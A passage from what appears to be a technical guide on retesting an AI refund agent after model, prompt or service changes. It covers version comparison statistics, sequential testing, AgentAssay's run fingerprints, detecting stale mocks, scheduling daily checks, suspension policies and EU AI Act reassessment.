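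A refund agent needs little memory, but a time limit can still affect its test results. If a busy test machine slows each lookup, a version that checks the order twice may time out while a version with fewer checks finishes. The shop should give both versions the same limits and record timeouts separately from wrong refunds.

### Comparing the new version with the old

The old version's stored score is a poor baseline, because the provider's servers, the judge or the test machine may have changed since. The shop should run the old version again as a control, alternating it with the new one so that any other change affects both.

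It can then look at individual requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed:

$$D = \Pr\bigl[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr],$$

where $g(x)$ is what a version does with request $x$, such as answering, refusing or handing it to a person. A value above zero is not a failure in itself, because the new outcome may be better. It identifies the requests that someone should inspect. The measure misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as a refund of 400 dollars instead of 40, so the shop also has to compare the details.

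Abbas and colleagues propose this without testing it in an experiment. With agents, the shop should also run the old version twice to measure how often outcomes change when the version stays the same, because many do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every request, two runs of the same version will differ in success or failure on $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of requests.

Suppose a team runs 200 requests twice on the old version and once on the new one. The pass/fail results differ between the two old-version runs on 20 requests, and between the old and new versions on 34. Of those 34, the new version fails 22 that the old one passed and passes 12 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so these results don't establish whether the new version is worse.

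The next step is to run those 22 requests ten more times on each version. Many of the differences will probably turn out to be chance. Where the old version keeps passing and the new one keeps failing, a person has to judge the harm. If the new version refers a disputed delivery date to staff instead of refusing the refund, the shop may prefer that and correct the scenario. If it refunds an order that the policy excludes, the shop should reject the version or fix it, even if it does well on other requests.

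It takes far more runs to establish that the overall success rate has fallen. For true rates $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, the number of independent runs needed per version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}}) + p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\bigr]}{(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

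$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 682.$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the shop should plan for about 690 runs of each version, or 1,380 in total. If it tests only for a fall rather than any change, about 540 per version are enough. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 200 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 89% would take nearly 15,000. Using the same requests for both versions can reduce these numbers if some requests are reliably easy and others reliably hard.

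### How AgentAssay tries to cut the cost

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. His testing program, AgentAssay, is designed to need fewer runs.

One method is sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the new version still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 85%. The program keeps a running total, adding $\ln(0.85/0.90) = -0.057$ for each success and $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405$ for each failure. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the drop, the version passes if the total falls to −1.56 and fails if it rises to 2.77.

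Twenty-eight successes in a row are enough to pass, and seven failures in a row are enough to fail. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would need about 120 runs on average, compared with about 250 for a fixed-size test. Part of the saving compared with 690 runs per version comes from treating the old version's 90% success rate as known instead of measuring it again.

In Bhardwaj's experiment, sequential testing needed 22 runs instead of 100. The tests could stop that early because every agent passed every run. An agent that fails occasionally would usually need more runs.

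AgentAssay also turns each run into a fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers describing features of the run, including the tools used, the number of steps, the length of the answer and the cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent. This can detect a change in behaviour that doesn't affect the success rate, such as an agent starting to look up every order three times.

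Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had a detection power of 86% and pass-or-fail testing had none. But the success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so pass-or-fail testing had no fall to detect, and the figures don't show that fingerprints are better at finding faults. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation. A fingerprint can also change because the agent writes shorter emails, or stay the same when it refunds the wrong customer. Fingerprints therefore seem useful for deciding what to investigate, but not whether to release the agent.

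The claimed saving of 100% comes from analysing stored trajectories without any new runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theory that this can't show whether a new version has become worse, because the new version has no stored trajectories yet. Using stored trajectories instead of rerunning the old version can halve the cost, but the shop loses its protection against undeclared changes.

Bhardwaj also suggests doing most of the runs with a cheaper model that behaves similarly. That might help when the shop has changed only its instructions, but if it has changed the model, it has to test the new one.

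### When mocks go stale

A mock imitates a service as it was when somebody wrote the mock. Suppose the payment company starts expecting amounts in cents instead of dollars. The mock still treats 40 as 40 dollars, so every test passes, but in live use the recipient gets 40 cents.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* warns that a workflow can fail when another team changes an input format, even if every service responds normally. AWS recommends simulating such changes and checking that the agent fails with a clear message and passes the problem to a person. These scenarios show how the agent handles a change, but the shop also has to find out when the real service changes.

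An ordinary script can look for changes every day without calling a language model:

1. Fetch the tool's current schema, the formal description of its inputs and outputs, and compare it with the copy saved when the mock last matched. Tools that use MCP supply their names, descriptions and input formats on request. A new description matters even if the format is the same, because the model reads it when choosing a tool.
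2. Repeat the comparison between the mock and the payment company's test mode, ignoring reference numbers and times, and include some requests that the service ought to reject.
3. Check a sample of recent live replies against the mock's schema. This can reveal a new value, such as a refund status of "pending", that none of the test requests produced.

The first check finds a renamed field but can miss the switch to cents if the field is still called "amount" and still contains a whole number. The second check finds the switch by comparing the refunds in the two ledgers, provided the company has updated its test mode. If it hasn't, the program that compares live payments with their orders can still find the error.

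When the mock and the real service disagree, the shop should update the mock and repeat every scenario that uses it. It should also treat results since the last successful comparison as doubtful. The same applies to recordings, except that they need replacing because they can't be updated.

### Choosing when to retest

The basic policy is to retest after every declared change. AWS recommends keeping known failures as regression tests, running them automatically whenever the agent's behaviour changes, and blocking the release if the agent handles failures worse than before. It also recommends reviewing the scenarios every quarter and adding failures from live use.

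This policy catches problems only if the tests include the right conditions. Anthropic knew about all three of its changes to Claude Code and had tested them, but its tests missed the problems. The policy also can't catch a serving fault, because nobody tells the shop that anything has changed.

Testing on a regular schedule provides some protection against unannounced changes. AWS advises running fault experiments at least monthly and holding quarterly exercises in which staff deliberately cause failures and practise responding. These exercises can expose a missing alarm or an outdated emergency procedure. But a fault that begins the day after a monthly test could go unnoticed for weeks.

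Small daily checks find large changes much faster. Suppose the shop runs 20 fixed requests every morning that the agent normally passes 99% of the time, and investigates if at least two fail. Ordinary variation will cause about six false alarms a year. If the success rate drops to 80%, the check has a 93% chance of raising an alarm on the first morning. If it drops only to 95%, the chance is 26% each morning, or about 88% over a week. Twenty requests are far too few to detect a double payment that happens once in 1,000 runs.

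The strictest policy is to suspend the agent until it passes its tests again, as *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes for financial institutions. The proposed system regularly queries the provider for the model version in use. If it has changed, the system suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and requires new tests. It allows no exceptions for agents in the top two of three risk tiers. The system also compares a hash of the agent's instructions with the approved hash at every use and suspends the agent if they differ.

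The system was tested only in a simulation of 17 agents without real language models, so its effect on live failures is unknown. Asking for the version reveals only changes the provider reports. The hash is more dependable because the institution controls the text being hashed.

If the shop suspended the whole refund agent whenever a daily check failed, false alarms would interrupt all of its work needlessly. The shop could instead suspend only the refund tool. The agent could still look up orders and answer questions, while staff issued refunds until the tests passed. For a declared change, the old version can keep working while the shop tests the new one, unless the provider has already retired the old model.

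The law limits this choice in some fields. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that judges whether people qualify for credit generally would. The credit system's provider therefore has a reason to plan for model updates in the first assessment and specify how it will test them.

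Zhou points out in the framework for regulated software that a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated document can change a product's behaviour without a visible change to its code. Such a change may require reassessment or even a notice to the regulator, so a company that monitors only its own code could miss that obligation.
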